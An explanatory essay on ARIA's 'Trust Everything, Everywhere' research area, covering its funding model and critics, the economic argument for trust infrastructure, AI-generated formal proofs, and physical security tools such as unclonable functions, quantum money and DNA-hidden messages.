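# ARIA's "Trust Everything, Everywhere" opportunity space and its founding thesis

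## What the document is and how ARIA came to publish it

"Trust Everything, Everywhere" is a research area at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of science in the United Kingdom. It is also the title of the short document that defined the area in July 2025. Alex Obadia wrote it as one of ARIA's Programme Directors, the scientists and engineers the agency hires for a fixed term to set a research direction and choose what to fund. The document is about software that affects the physical world. Obadia (2025) expects that people will soon print medicines from an online file, send a robot on errands or order an experiment from a laboratory that runs itself. Obadia argues that the internet's security tools are not enough to make such dealings safe between strangers, and that researchers should build new ones, some of them based on physics, chemistry and biology.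 A second version, Obadia and Ammann's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2026), replaced the first on 3 August 2026.

### The agency

Parliament created ARIA by an Act of 2022, and the agency opened in January 2023. It is funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was inspired by DARPA, the US military's research agency (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). DARPA's most famous product is the computer network that grew into the internet. The agency gives individual programme managers money and wide freedom to pursue unlikely technologies.

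ARIA adopted that arrangement without the military customer. The US armed forces could buy whatever DARPA's researchers invented, while ARIA has to interest private investors. *ARIA*, a hostile report published in March 2026 by ETC Group, a small campaigning collective, points out this difference. It also gives the agency's first budget, £800 million over five years, and notes that Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law. ARIA says it works with "a high degree of autonomy". According to its *A new chapter* (2025), the agency had 16 Programme Directors and had committed more than £400 million by late June 2025, two weeks before Obadia's document came out.

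### From opportunity space to funding call

ARIA calls a research area like this one an "opportunity space". ARIA (2023) set three tests for such a space: it must be important if true, meaning that success could give society a significant new capability; under-explored relative to its potential impact; and ripe, meaning that new people, perspectives or money could change what is possible. ARIA illustrated the tests with robot bodies. They matter because the share of the world's population aged 65 and over will triple between 2000 and 2100, causing shortages of physical labour. They were under-explored because advances in computing and sensing had improved how robots process information, but their bodies had lagged behind. They were ripe because progress in materials, manufacturing and control had let engineers use new designs.

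To pass the first test, a director has to show that an idea would matter if it worked, but does not yet need evidence that it will work.

That evidence is meant to arrive in stages. The opportunity space comes first and funds nothing by itself. Within it, the director writes a programme thesis, which argues for one specific programme and has to meet a different standard. *Scaling Trust*, the ARIA thesis that eventually came out of Obadia's space, lists requirements including that the work could bring massive social and economic returns and would be unlikely to happen without ARIA. ARIA publishes the thesis for comment too, and in most cases then calls for funding applications. The first group of directors' seven programmes ranged from nearly £50 million to £81 million.

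Alongside its programmes, ARIA awards smaller grants called "opportunity seeds" for speculative work that belongs in the space but falls outside the programmes' direct scope. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page lists them at up to an initial £500,000 each. Obadia's space also had an extra step before there was a full programme thesis. On 15 October 2025, ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) call for exploratory projects offered up to £20,000 per project for at most three months of work, to inform the programme's direction and start building a community around it.

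### Obadia's route to ARIA

Obadia came from the blockchain industry. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single party controls, and whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can choose their order. That power is worth money because a trader who buys just before someone else's large purchase can profit from the price rise. The industry calls this profit "maximal extractable value". Obadia co-founded Flashbots, a company whose research, according to ARIA, gave rise to the business of dealing in maximal extractable value. His biography in ARIA's corporate plan, *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), credits Flashbots' software with helping to generate nearly £1.7 billion, while the one on ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page gives the figure as nearly £2 billion. Neither explains who received the money. Both biographies also mention an interest in quantum cryptography, which protects information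 using the laws of quantum physics.

Obadia joined ARIA in April 2025 as part of its second cohort of directors. Applicants had to say what they would do with £50 million to bring about a step-change in human progress. ARIA chose eight of more than 300 applicants after interviews with its leadership, a technical interview with outside experts, and a day on which the finalists presented ideas to one another. ARIA's *How we found our new Programme Directors* (2025) mentions a criterion new for this cohort, "value perception", the ability to connect a technical idea to its real-world uses. This criterion may help explain why a document about cryptography opens with medicines and errands and promises trillion-pound markets.

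In *Opportunity spaces*, Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in 2026, recalls that new directors at that time spent their first months defining an opportunity space. Obadia's appeared on 11 July 2025, about three months after the cohort arrived. ARIA published the new documents separately: *Sculpting Innate Immunity* (Wang, 2025), which set out another second-cohort space, had appeared on 4 June. ARIA posted version 1 of Obadia's document on its website as a designed PDF, along with a plainer accessible edition. The text also served as an announcement, with invitations to sign up for updates, suggest programmes and propose new directions.

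### Three pages

Version 1 of ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) is three pages long. The first page repeats the three tests, summarises the idea in three paragraphs and states three core beliefs: that new trust infrastructure will make possible an economy that joins software to physical things, that formal security reasoning is the key to designing it, and that AI will make it available to everyone.

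The second page is a diagram of "observations", which Obadia offers as signs that the area is important, under-explored and ripe. It runs from the present into the future and sets security tools beside the applications they might support. Encryption and digital signatures appear at the near end, with online shopping and private messaging. Later entries include "tamper-proof sensors?", "verifiable GPS?" and "secure brain to brain comms?", and three entries are only question marks.

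The last page lists 55 sources under four headings. Seven are listed as inspiration, including a science fiction novel, *The Quantum Thief*, and two essays by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Fourteen come under "Nature cryptography?", sixteen under "Programmable reality" and eighteen under programmable cryptography, secure systems and trust. The sources include peer-reviewed papers, company websites, blog posts and descriptions of five DARPA programmes. They form a reading list, and no claim in the text cites a particular entry, so readers have to search for the source of the £24 trillion figure for today's digital economy. Below the sources are a feedback form, an offer of roundtables and the next step, a programme of £10 million to £100 million.

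### Encryption, signatures and formal security

The beliefs on the first page take three ideas from cryptography for granted.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. In its oldest form, the sender and recipient must agree on a shared key beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that need by giving each person two keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to lock a message, but only that person's private key can unlock it. Two parties who have never met can then set up a private channel, as a shopper's browser does with an unfamiliar website before sending a card number.

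A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The signer runs the message and the private key through an algorithm to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to this message and came from the holder of the private key. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails. The signature doesn't hide the message or guarantee that it is true. For example, the signature on a statement that a vial contains insulin proves which key signed the statement, but not what is in the vial.

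Formal security reasoning is how cryptographers justify confidence in such tools. They write down what an attacker can do and what must stay protected, then prove the protection from explicit assumptions. For encryption the usual definition takes the form of a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, a referee tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker has to tell which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage as

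|P(correct guess) − 1/2|

and call the scheme secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can raise this above a negligible amount. The game for signatures is different. The attacker may ask for valid signatures on any messages at all, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed.

The proof that follows is usually conditional. It shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume would take any attacker too long, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. This assumption is called computational hardness, and if it is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

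The guarantee is also limited to the attacks defined in the game. The accessible edition of ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* says formal security helps to build software that nobody can cheat, rob or misuse. That is too strong. A proof about encryption rules out only the attacks it models, which do not include a thief copying the key from a stolen laptop. The problem is harder for physical systems, because it is much more difficult to list everything an attacker could do to a vial than to a string of digits. Obadia acknowledges in the same document that physical systems are difficult to formalise and that the link between the digital and the physical is difficult to secure.

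### How the model shaped the scope

ARIA's purpose for version 1 explains much that looks odd about it. An opportunity space has to serve as the foundation for several multi-year programmes, as well as the seed grants. A paper on, say, detecting counterfeit computer chips would have been easier to assess, but it would have left little room for a second programme. Obadia's text covers chips, quantum states, DNA, new materials and brain signals, all linked by a question about trust. The drawback of this breadth is that version 1 contains no milestones and doesn't state what result would count against it. ARIA does ask for such things later. Under its corporate plan, it should not fund a project if nobody can define success for it.

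ARIA also left the document unfinished on purpose. It said in 2023 that it was publishing its thinking "in real time", and asked readers what it was missing and whom it should talk to. In its corporate plan, ARIA presents this as part of its approach to ethics, since outsiders see the opportunity space and the programme thesis before any call for applications opens. The question marks in the diagram are therefore partly there to invite comment. They also make the document hard to refute, because showing that one item is impossible removes an example without disproving the thesis.

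The choice of subject depended heavily on Obadia. ARIA told applicants for the second cohort that they would design a programme around their own scientific or technical vision, then fund and direct the projects to carry it out. Obadia is the only named author of version 1, and its mix of cryptography, quantum physics and markets closely fits Obadia's career. A director from materials science might have recognised the same gap but described it quite differently.

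### The argument over individual directors

ETC Group objects to this dependence on individuals. Its report portrays ARIA as an agency built around supposed geniuses who both imagine the research areas and control the money spent in them. The group traces the idea to Dominic Cummings, the adviser to Boris Johnson who campaigned for a British DARPA and wanted brilliant people left to themselves. It also quotes James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute, who calls importing an American institutional model from the 1960s "a very flawed way" to fix British research. ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law strengthens the objection, because it makes it harder for outsiders to find out how a director reached a decision.

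The report is a polemic. Its two case studies, geoengineering and synthetic plants, are relevant to Obadia's space because they share its structure. In one of the report's own examples, Angie Burnett, a plant scientist in the first cohort, seems to have arrived intending to work on food security and settled on "programmable plants" in discussion with ARIA's leadership. If so, directors have less freedom than the word "genius" implies, though the people who influence them are still inside the agency.

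ARIA defends the discretion by arguing that committees weed out unusual ideas. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, told Parliament that if every expert thought a programme was brilliant, someone was probably already doing it, and if every expert thought it was hopeless, it probably was. He said the promising programmes were those that divided the experts evenly. A panel that needs agreement would tend to reject those proposals, so someone has to be free to go ahead without agreement.

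The second part of the defence is that directors serve fixed terms, typically three years with a possible extension of two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (April 2026) argues that the deadline creates urgency for directors and the teams they fund. Fisher, who worked at DARPA before joining ARIA, calls a fixed term "an invitation to be bold". In an August 2026 appeal for a third cohort, Fisher again offered directors the resources and autonomy to set the direction themselves.

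The time limit on a director's term restricts how long one person's judgement can steer public money, but it is a weak answer to ETC Group because the director chooses the subject in the first few months and the contracts are signed by the time the term ends. A bad choice therefore has to be caught early, and for version 1 the checks were mainly ARIA's leadership and the people who filled in the feedback form. Since Fisher's reorganisation of August 2026, new directors have joined spaces that ARIA has already defined.

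## The argument that missing trust infrastructure holds back the physical economy

Version 1 makes its economic case in a few sentences. Obadia's reasoning has five steps:

1. Encryption and digital signatures made the internet secure enough to support a digital economy now worth £24 trillion.
2. Those tools do not extend to physical things.
3. Software increasingly acts on the physical world, through printers, robots and automated laboratories.
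4. Dealings of this kind therefore carry a "trust overhead", which makes them slower, costlier and less certain, or stops them from happening.
5. New trust infrastructure would remove the overhead and open up cyber-physical markets worth trillions of pounds.

Trust overhead is the extra burden people take on because they can't check on each other. A drug company that can't tell whether a remote laboratory ran its experiment has to pay for a repeat, send an observer, or stay with a laboratory it already knows. ARIA's accessible edition links lower overhead to more competition. If buyers can verify a stranger's work, a newcomer doesn't need a long record to win their business. In version 2, ARIA goes further and says trust is becoming "the bottleneck to collective flourishing".

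### Protocols written on demand

Obadia's third core belief is about AI. A security protocol is a fixed sequence of messages and checks that two or more parties follow. Experts design a small number of protocols at great expense, and everyone reuses them. A browser, for example, follows the same protocol with millions of different shops. Physical dealings vary more. A tablet printer, a delivery robot and a DNA laboratory all need different checks, and few such dealings would justify hiring a team of cryptographers. ARIA's document proposes that AI systems write a custom protocol for each dealing on the spot, which would reduce the cost of security and therefore the trust overhead.

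The AI would assemble these protocols partly from "programmable cryptography", a family of tools that protect computations as well as messages. Obadia lists three.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove to a shop that her government-signed identity document shows she is over 18, without revealing her name or date of birth.

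Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three rival pharmacies want to know their combined stock of a scarce drug. One has 40 packs. It splits that number into three random pieces, such as 13, −52 and 79, keeps one and sends one to each rival. The others do the same. Each pharmacy then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the combined stock, but no pharmacy learns what either of the others has.

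Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read. A patient could encrypt her weight and kidney test results and send them to a company that calculates doses. The company's server would do the arithmetic on the encrypted numbers and return an answer that only the patient can decrypt. This takes far more computing than the same calculation on unencrypted data.

Obadia wrote in 2025 that such tools were becoming practical, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* thesis later repeated the point and added trusted hardware to the list. But all three protect calculations on data that somebody has already entered. If one pharmacy lies about its stock, the computation will return a wrong total with no sign of the error.

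### A printed medicine

Printing a medicine from an online file is the first example in version 1, though Obadia doesn't work it through. Suppose a drug company sells a file, a local pharmacy prints tablets from it using cartridges of ingredients, and a regulator has approved the arrangement. Everyone involved has something to verify:

- The patient needs to know that the tablet contains the right drug at the right dose. Signatures can show that a doctor wrote the prescription and that the drug company issued the file, but they can't show what is in the tablet.
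- The pharmacy needs a genuine file and pure ingredients. It can check the signature on the file and on the cartridge's electronic label. Someone may still have refilled the cartridge.
- The drug company needs to know that the pharmacy printed only the doses it paid for. The printer can sign a log of every job, but a pharmacy that has tampered with the printer can make it sign a false log.
- The regulator needs evidence that each batch met the standard. A laboratory can sign its test results, although the sample may have come from another batch.

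Signatures cannot show whether a person or sensor recorded a physical fact accurately. An automated laboratory, for example, could sign the results of an experiment it never ran.

### A small cost model

A rough model helps to separate the parts of the overhead. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and ARIA has published nothing like it. A deal goes ahead only if

V > D/n + C + p × L

where V is what the parties gain from the deal, D is the cost of designing the protocol, n is the number of times people use it, C is the cost of checking each deal, p is the chance that something goes wrong and L is the loss if it does.

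Suppose printing a course of tablets locally is worth £40 more to the parties than buying it the ordinary way. The protocol costs £200,000 to design and serves 10,000 sales, or £20 a sale. Checking costs another £15 a sale. One sale in 1,000 goes wrong and causes a loss of £20,000, which adds an expected loss of £20 a sale.

| | Design per use | Checking | Expected loss | Total | Worth doing at £40? |
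|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | £20 | £15 | £20 | £55 | No |
| AI cuts design cost by 90% | £2 | £15 | £20 | £37 | Yes |
| New physical checks | £20 | £5 | £5 | £30 | Yes |
| Both | £2 | £5 | £5 | £12 | Yes |
| AI design with a flaw that doubles the risk | £2 | £15 | £40 | £57 | No |

The belief in new infrastructure concerns the cost of checking and the expected loss, while the belief in AI mainly concerns the cost of design. How much design cost matters depends on volume. Over a million sales, the £200,000 protocol costs only 20p per sale, so AI saves almost nothing on each one. If the protocol is used only once, a 90% cut still leaves a bill of £20,000 on a £40 deal. Obadia's promise of a custom protocol for "any given" interaction therefore requires design to cost a few pounds at most. The row with the flaw shows that a cheaper but slightly less safe protocol can easily cost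 more than it saves.

### The £24 trillion

No entry in Obadia's reading list is obviously the source of the £24 trillion figure. But Miolene's *The $24 trillion digital boom* (January 2025) reported that Deemah AlYahya, head of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, had put the digital economy at $24 trillion for 2025. If ARIA's figure came from there, someone changed the currency sign without converting the amount, which would have been about £18 trillion in July 2025. This is a guess, but £24 trillion would have been roughly 30% of world output, whereas AlYahya's organisation claimed only 22% for 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Global Digital Economy Set to Reach $28 Trillion in 2026* (2025).

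The currency matters less than the large differences between other estimates. The International Telecommunication Union puts the digital economy at $6 trillion, or 6% of world output, according to Adepetun (2025), *Digital economy hits $6tr, 2.6b people lack access*. The International Data Center Authority's *2025全球数字经济报告* (2025 Global Digital Economy Report) applies a World Bank share of about 15% to get $16 trillion out of $108 trillion in 2024. The highest of these estimates comes from a Chinese government research academy, which counted $38.1 trillion in 47 countries in 2021, or 45% of their combined output, according to CGTN's *Digital Economy Becomes New Growth Engine For China And Other G20 Members*.

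The gap comes from differing definitions. Huawei's *A New Way to Estimate the Size of the Digital Economy* (2024) describes three. The core definition covers hardware and software businesses, the narrow one adds online businesses such as shops and streaming services, and the broad one includes all activity that digital technology significantly improves. The Chinese academy uses the broad definition, so its "digital economy" includes some of what a steelworks earns by scheduling its furnaces with software, which has little to do with encryption between strangers.

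Even a count of online trade would be a poor measure of what cryptography made possible. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* puts e-commerce sales in 46 economies at nearly $28 trillion in 2024. That figure is turnover, so a component can be counted once when a parts maker sells it and again as part of the finished machine. The definition also covers any order placed through a system built for ordering, so a car factory's automated order to a supplier it has used for twenty years counts in full, even if the factory pays by cheque.

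### Did cryptography cause it?

Much of this trade would probably not exist without encryption, because few people would type a card number into a website if others could read it in transit. But much of it would probably not exist without broadband, cheap computers or parcel delivery either. Crediting each of these four with the whole digital economy would count the same trillions four times. Encryption made the growth of online trade possible, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused that growth. A new security tool could likewise make a market possible that nobody wants to enter.

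Cryptography has also never covered the physical side of online shopping. Encryption protects the card number on its way to the seller, but it doesn't ensure that the seller sends the right shoes. Refund rules, consumer law and customer reviews deal with that. In the UK, for example, the law makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for most purchases between £100 and £30,000. So in Obadia's central example, institutions handled the physical side of the transaction, which allowed the market to grow.

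### What law, insurance, inspection and reputation already do

About $92 trillion of world output is outside the digital economy, based on the International Data Center Authority's figures. Most people who buy a medicine have never met its manufacturer and couldn't test the tablets. They rely on a regulator that inspects the factory, a pharmacist who could lose their licence and a company that patients can sue. In the cost model, inspection lets many buyers share one checking cost, while liability and reputation reduce the chance of a loss by making cheating less attractive. Insurance mostly spreads the loss among many people, although insurers may also require precautions.

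These institutions work less well for some of the transactions Obadia has in mind. Inspecting one factory that makes ten million tablets adds almost nothing to the price of each, but if 10,000 pharmacies print tablets in small batches, inspecting them all to the same standard could cost more than the tablets. Courts are too slow and expensive for a £40 dispute with a seller abroad. A new supplier has no reputation yet, and a robot that runs errands for strangers has no assets of its own to seize. There is a good case that better verification would help with small, fast or distant transactions like these. But that case is much narrower than the claim that missing tools hold back the cyber-physical economy as a whole, and version 1 contains no estimate of any industry's overhead that would support the claim of "trillion-pound" markets.

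Removing the overhead would not remove the need for trust either. *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020) disputes the idea that blockchains let people do without trust. It argues that code and mathematics can give people confidence in a system by making it more predictable, but that this confidence depends on the people who run and govern the system behaving properly. Similarly, if a tablet printer had a tamper-resistant sensor, the patient would rely less on the pharmacist and more on whoever made the sensor, issued its keys and approves its software updates. That may be a good exchange, particularly if one sensor maker is easier to monitor than 10,000 pharmacies, but a failure by that maker would affect every printer at once.

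### A political reason for the same tools

On 13 and 14 October 2025 ARIA held a workshop to help shape the first programme in the space. Discussions there inspired an essay by a member of the Ethereum community. The essay argues for trust infrastructure as much on grounds of power as of trade. It warns that if a few companies control machines that can sense, remember everything and act in the world, those companies could take most of the benefit of automation and a good deal of political power. It proposes combining cryptography, privacy tools, open-source technology and decentralised systems, with Ethereum used to check the proofs that machines give one another.

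Obadia's economic argument alone gives no reason to prefer cryptography, because a large platform could also reduce the trust overhead by inspecting every printer and compensating every victim. The missing reason is the fear that such a platform might misuse its position.

The essay also argues for chips that outsiders can inspect, because a flaw in a chip can undo the guarantees of all the software running on it. Fully open manufacturing processes exist only for chips about 20 years behind the commercial state of the art, and people mainly use these processes for teaching. A faster route is to publish a chip's logic while keeping the factory layout private, as the OpenTitan project does. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the logic, though they can't confirm that the factory built what the designers published.

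The Ethereum proposal is the weakest part. A blockchain can check that a robot's proof is valid, but not that the robot delivered the parcel. The author does acknowledge a risk omitted from version 1, that a protocol that helps honest strangers cooperate could also help attackers coordinate undetected.

### What AI can do towards writing the protocols

Obadia's belief about AI has gained more support since July 2025 than any other part of the economic argument. Formal proofs about software used to take years of expert labour. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

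In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks. It started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crashes it, but can cover only the inputs they try. The team restated 239 of these tests as mathematical claims that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines, far more than people could review,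 but nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning because Rocq checks it.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The seL4 proof established that the software does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. Claude's proofs also assumed a single-threaded program on a model of RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) went beyond RISC-V, presenting a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the more complicated design in most personal computers and servers. That project used AI models guided by human experts.

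Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* comes closer to what Obadia described, because it dealt with a cryptographic protocol, VEIL. Claude's verification uncovered a bug and took between one and two times as long as writing the paper on the protocol. People still had to check that the formal statements meant what they intended. In one case a mistake in the human-trusted definitions had weakened a theorem, and the team found most such problems only after building a special review tool. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the same shift, in which proofs become easy to produce and the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

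This is a serious difficulty for protocols on demand. In all of these projects, people designed the software or protocol beforehand, and experts could judge whether the claims about it were the right ones. Obadia's AI would have to design a protocol and state its goals for a patient and a pharmacist who can't understand either one, and finish while they waited.

AI already helps find mistakes in the existing building blocks. Axiom, a cryptography company, describes a flaw in Orchard, the zero-knowledge system behind private payments in the cryptocurrency Zcash. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. An attacker with the same model could have found it first, so AI analysis reduces expected losses only where defenders use it promptly.

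The remaining gap is larger for a physical device. Claude's method could plausibly prove that a tablet printer's software never crashes, whatever file it receives within the size limit. A more ambitious proof could show that the software always instructs the nozzle to release the prescribed amount. Neither proof would cover a blocked nozzle, a counterfeit cartridge, a sensor that someone has warmed to distort its reading, or a chip that behaves differently from its model. To cover these failures in a proof, engineers would have to describe how the ingredients, sensors and attacker can behave, then test real devices to check that description. AI can help write the description, but the proof checker won't catch a wrong assumption about the nozzle.

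## Security tools built from physics, chemistry and biology

Obadia's second core belief is that formal security reasoning can produce building blocks for the physical world as well as for software. Some would rest on a new assumption, that an attack fails because quantum physics forbids it or because no factory can work precisely enough, rather than because a calculation takes too long. Others would store information in a new medium, such as DNA. Four examples from the source list in ARIA's document are developed far enough to judge.

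### Fingerprints in glass and silicon

A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. *Physical One-Way Functions* (Pappu, 2000) used scattered laser light instead of arithmetic. Pappu and three colleagues at MIT published the main experiment in 2002. They set tiny glass spheres at random in blocks of clear epoxy, each measuring 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres and containing about a cent's worth of material. Laser light passing through a block scatters off the spheres and forms a speckle pattern of bright and dark spots. A camera photographs the pattern, and software reduces the photograph to a string of 2,400 bits. Moving the laser by 60 micrometres gives an unrelated string, so one block can produce more than 20 billion strings.

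A bank could use such a block as a token:

1. Before issuing the token, the bank shines the laser from several randomly chosen positions. It stores each position (the challenge) with the resulting string (the response).
2. Later, a customer puts the token into a reader that the bank doesn't trust, and the bank sends one stored challenge.
3. The bank accepts the token if the reader's response is close enough to the stored one.
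4. The bank never uses that challenge again, so an eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the answer.

A reading only has to be "close enough" because physical measurements are noisy. The team read four tokens at 144 angles each. Strings from different tokens or angles differed in half their bits on average, as random strings would, but rereading the same token at the same angle after ordinary handling changed a quarter of the bits. The team therefore rejected a token if more than 41% of the bits had changed, which would reject a genuine token about 1% of the time. Reading the token from several angles reduces that error. A token with a hole half a millimetre wide failed because 46% of its bits had changed.

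A forger could try to copy the block, which means placing the spheres to within a fraction of a micrometre, or to calculate its responses. The team estimated that the calculation would take about 10²⁶ operations. That was infeasible in 2002, but AI developers now use more operations than that to train a single large model. The token is still not broken, because the forger would need an exact map of the spheres and would have to repeat the calculation for each response. But its protection depends on the price of computing, much as that of ordinary cryptography does.

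Silicon chips have fingerprints too, because no factory can make two chips exactly alike. Engineers call any such object a physical unclonable function, or PUF. In the best-known chip design, two electrical signals race through 64 stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap tracks at one stage. The response is 1 if the first signal wins and 0 if the second does. The gap at the finish is

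Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₅x₆₅

Each x is +1 or −1, and anyone can compute it from the challenge. The weights w come from the chip's tiny imperfections. There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges but only 65 unknown weights, and a learning program can estimate the weights from a few thousand observed races. It can then answer challenges that the chip has never received.

Designers responded by combining several races. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* dates the first learning attacks to 2004 and reports that designers expected simple additions to stop them. By 2013, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues had modelled chips that combined five races, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*. In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, Becker (2015) attacked a commercial radio tag that used a fingerprint of this kind. Becker's method exploits noise, because a response that flips between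 readings reveals a race that was nearly a tie.

Optical tokens are harder to model, but it can be done. In *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues (2013) built a token with the laser, scattering material and camera in one small package. According to *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023), an attacker who had the raw speckle images could predict its behaviour with extremely high accuracy. Light waves simply add together in an ordinary scattering material, so the pattern is much easier to learn than it looks.

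Some recent work tries to measure such attacks properly. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) scores a learning program with the advantage formula that cryptographers use for encryption. Cryptographers prove a limit on what any realistic attacker can achieve, but this score covers only the attacks that researchers have tried. The paper also recommends that designers report how many responses an attacker needs. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) addresses the same problem. For optical authentication, *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm* (2025) applies an image-recognition method that can match pictures even after they shift or rotate.

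Chip fingerprints are also vulnerable during manufacture. In design-level tests, *TroPUF* (2026) added hidden malicious circuits to four kinds of chip fingerprint. While the circuits were inactive, a machine-learning program predicted the fingerprints' responses no better than chance, so this test did not reveal the tampering. Once triggered, the circuits made the responses more than 99% predictable.

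### A fingerprint or a stored key

An ordinary secure chip proves its identity by using a stored private key to sign a random number that the checker sends. The stored key is the chip's weakness. Skilled engineers can tamper with chips that hold such secrets, as MIT News pointed out in its 2002 account of Pappu's work.

A fingerprint leaves no key in memory for a thief to read while the power is off. But a checker who queries it directly needs a secret list of earlier responses, which eventually runs out. Many products therefore use a simpler fingerprint with few or no challenges. The chip measures itself when it starts up, corrects for noise and turns the result into a key for ordinary cryptography. Rührmair and colleagues consider their learning attacks less relevant to this type because it doesn't reveal responses that an attacker could learn from.

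| | Stored key | Fingerprint queried directly | Fingerprint turned into a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker needs | A public key | A secret list of responses | A public key |
| Number of checks | Unlimited | Limited by the list | Unlimited |
| Key in memory with power off | Yes | No | No |
| Typical attack | Extract the key | Learn to predict responses | Read the key while the chip runs |
| Relies on computational hardness | Yes | Not for the check itself | Yes |

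The third design is the most practical, but it is only a better way to store a key. The signature still depends on computational hardness, so the design supports Obadia's belief less than the phrase "physical one-way function" suggests.

### Quantum money

Stephen Wiesner's quantum money, conceived around 1970 and published in 1983, does escape that dependence. A bank issues a note with a serial number and a set of light particles. It prepares each particle at random in one of four states: vertical, horizontal or one of two diagonals. Only the bank knows which state it chose for each particle. To check a note, the bank looks up the serial number and measures each particle in the right orientation. A forger who measures a diagonal particle as if it were vertical or horizontal gets a random answer and destroys the original state.

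The forger can't copy the particles without measuring them either, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine could copy both upright states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine would turn the diagonal state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two copies of the diagonal state would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state.

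A forger can still make imperfect copies, so the bank needs to know how often they pass. A simple forger picks an orientation at random, measures the particle, and makes two particles to match. Half the time the guess is right and both particles pass. When it is wrong, each passes with probability 1/2, so both pass in a quarter of those cases. The forger's chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8 per particle. Abel Molina, Thomas Vidick and John Watrous proved in 2012 that the best possible attack succeeds with probability 3/4 per particle, and (3/4)ⁿ for a note with n particles. With 100 particles that is 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

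That figure applies to a single attempt to turn one note into two when the bank tolerates no errors. If the bank returns notes that fail, a forger can swap one particle at a time, watch whether the note passes, and eventually learn the whole note. A bank that allows for noise by tolerating errors in more than about 15% of the particles will accept two good forgeries. In this scheme, only the bank can check a note. Researchers have proposed quantum money that any shopkeeper could verify, but those schemes again need computational assumptions.

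The practical obstacle is storage. In 2025 Julien Laurat's group in Paris ran Wiesner's scheme with a quantum memory, holding faint pulses of light in a cloud of cold atoms before checking them. Earlier experiments had measured the light as soon as it arrived. The 2025 experiment shows that storage can be accurate enough for the scheme, but a usable banknote would have to preserve its quantum states for days in someone's pocket.

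### Messages in DNA and protein

Obadia's example of a new medium is a message in a strand of DNA, hidden among irrelevant strands. Catherine Clelland, Viviana Risca and Carter Bancroft did this in 1999. They wrote a 23-character message about the Normandy landings as 69 DNA letters, three per character, and put a 20-letter marker at each end. They mixed the strand with fragments of human DNA and dried the mixture onto a printed full stop. A recipient who knows both markers can use a standard laboratory reaction to copy only the message strand, then read it.

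According to ARIA, an attacker without the right information would have to sequence the entire mixture. That was very difficult in 1999, but sequencing a human genome, which cost about $100 million in 2001, now costs less than $1,000. A computer can also quickly pick out a strand that matches nothing in the human genome. The sender could encrypt the text before writing it, but the message's secrecy would then depend mostly on the encryption.

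Laboratories can copy DNA easily, but nobody knows how to copy a protein without first working out its sequence, and the usual way of reading a protein destroys the sample. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, a 2022 paper by Ghada Almashaqbeh and colleagues, describes a vault that relies on both facts to limit password guesses. The owner stores a secret in a protein with a short tag determined by the password, then mixes it with decoys carrying other tags. A user with the right password chooses the matching antibody, pulls out the right protein and reads it. Each wrong guess uses up some of the sample.

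If the password is a four-digit PIN, a thief with an encrypted file can try all 10,000 possibilities in moments. If the vial holds enough protein for only ten attempts, the thief has a 0.1% chance of guessing the PIN. Phones also limit guesses, but they rely on a chip to count them correctly.

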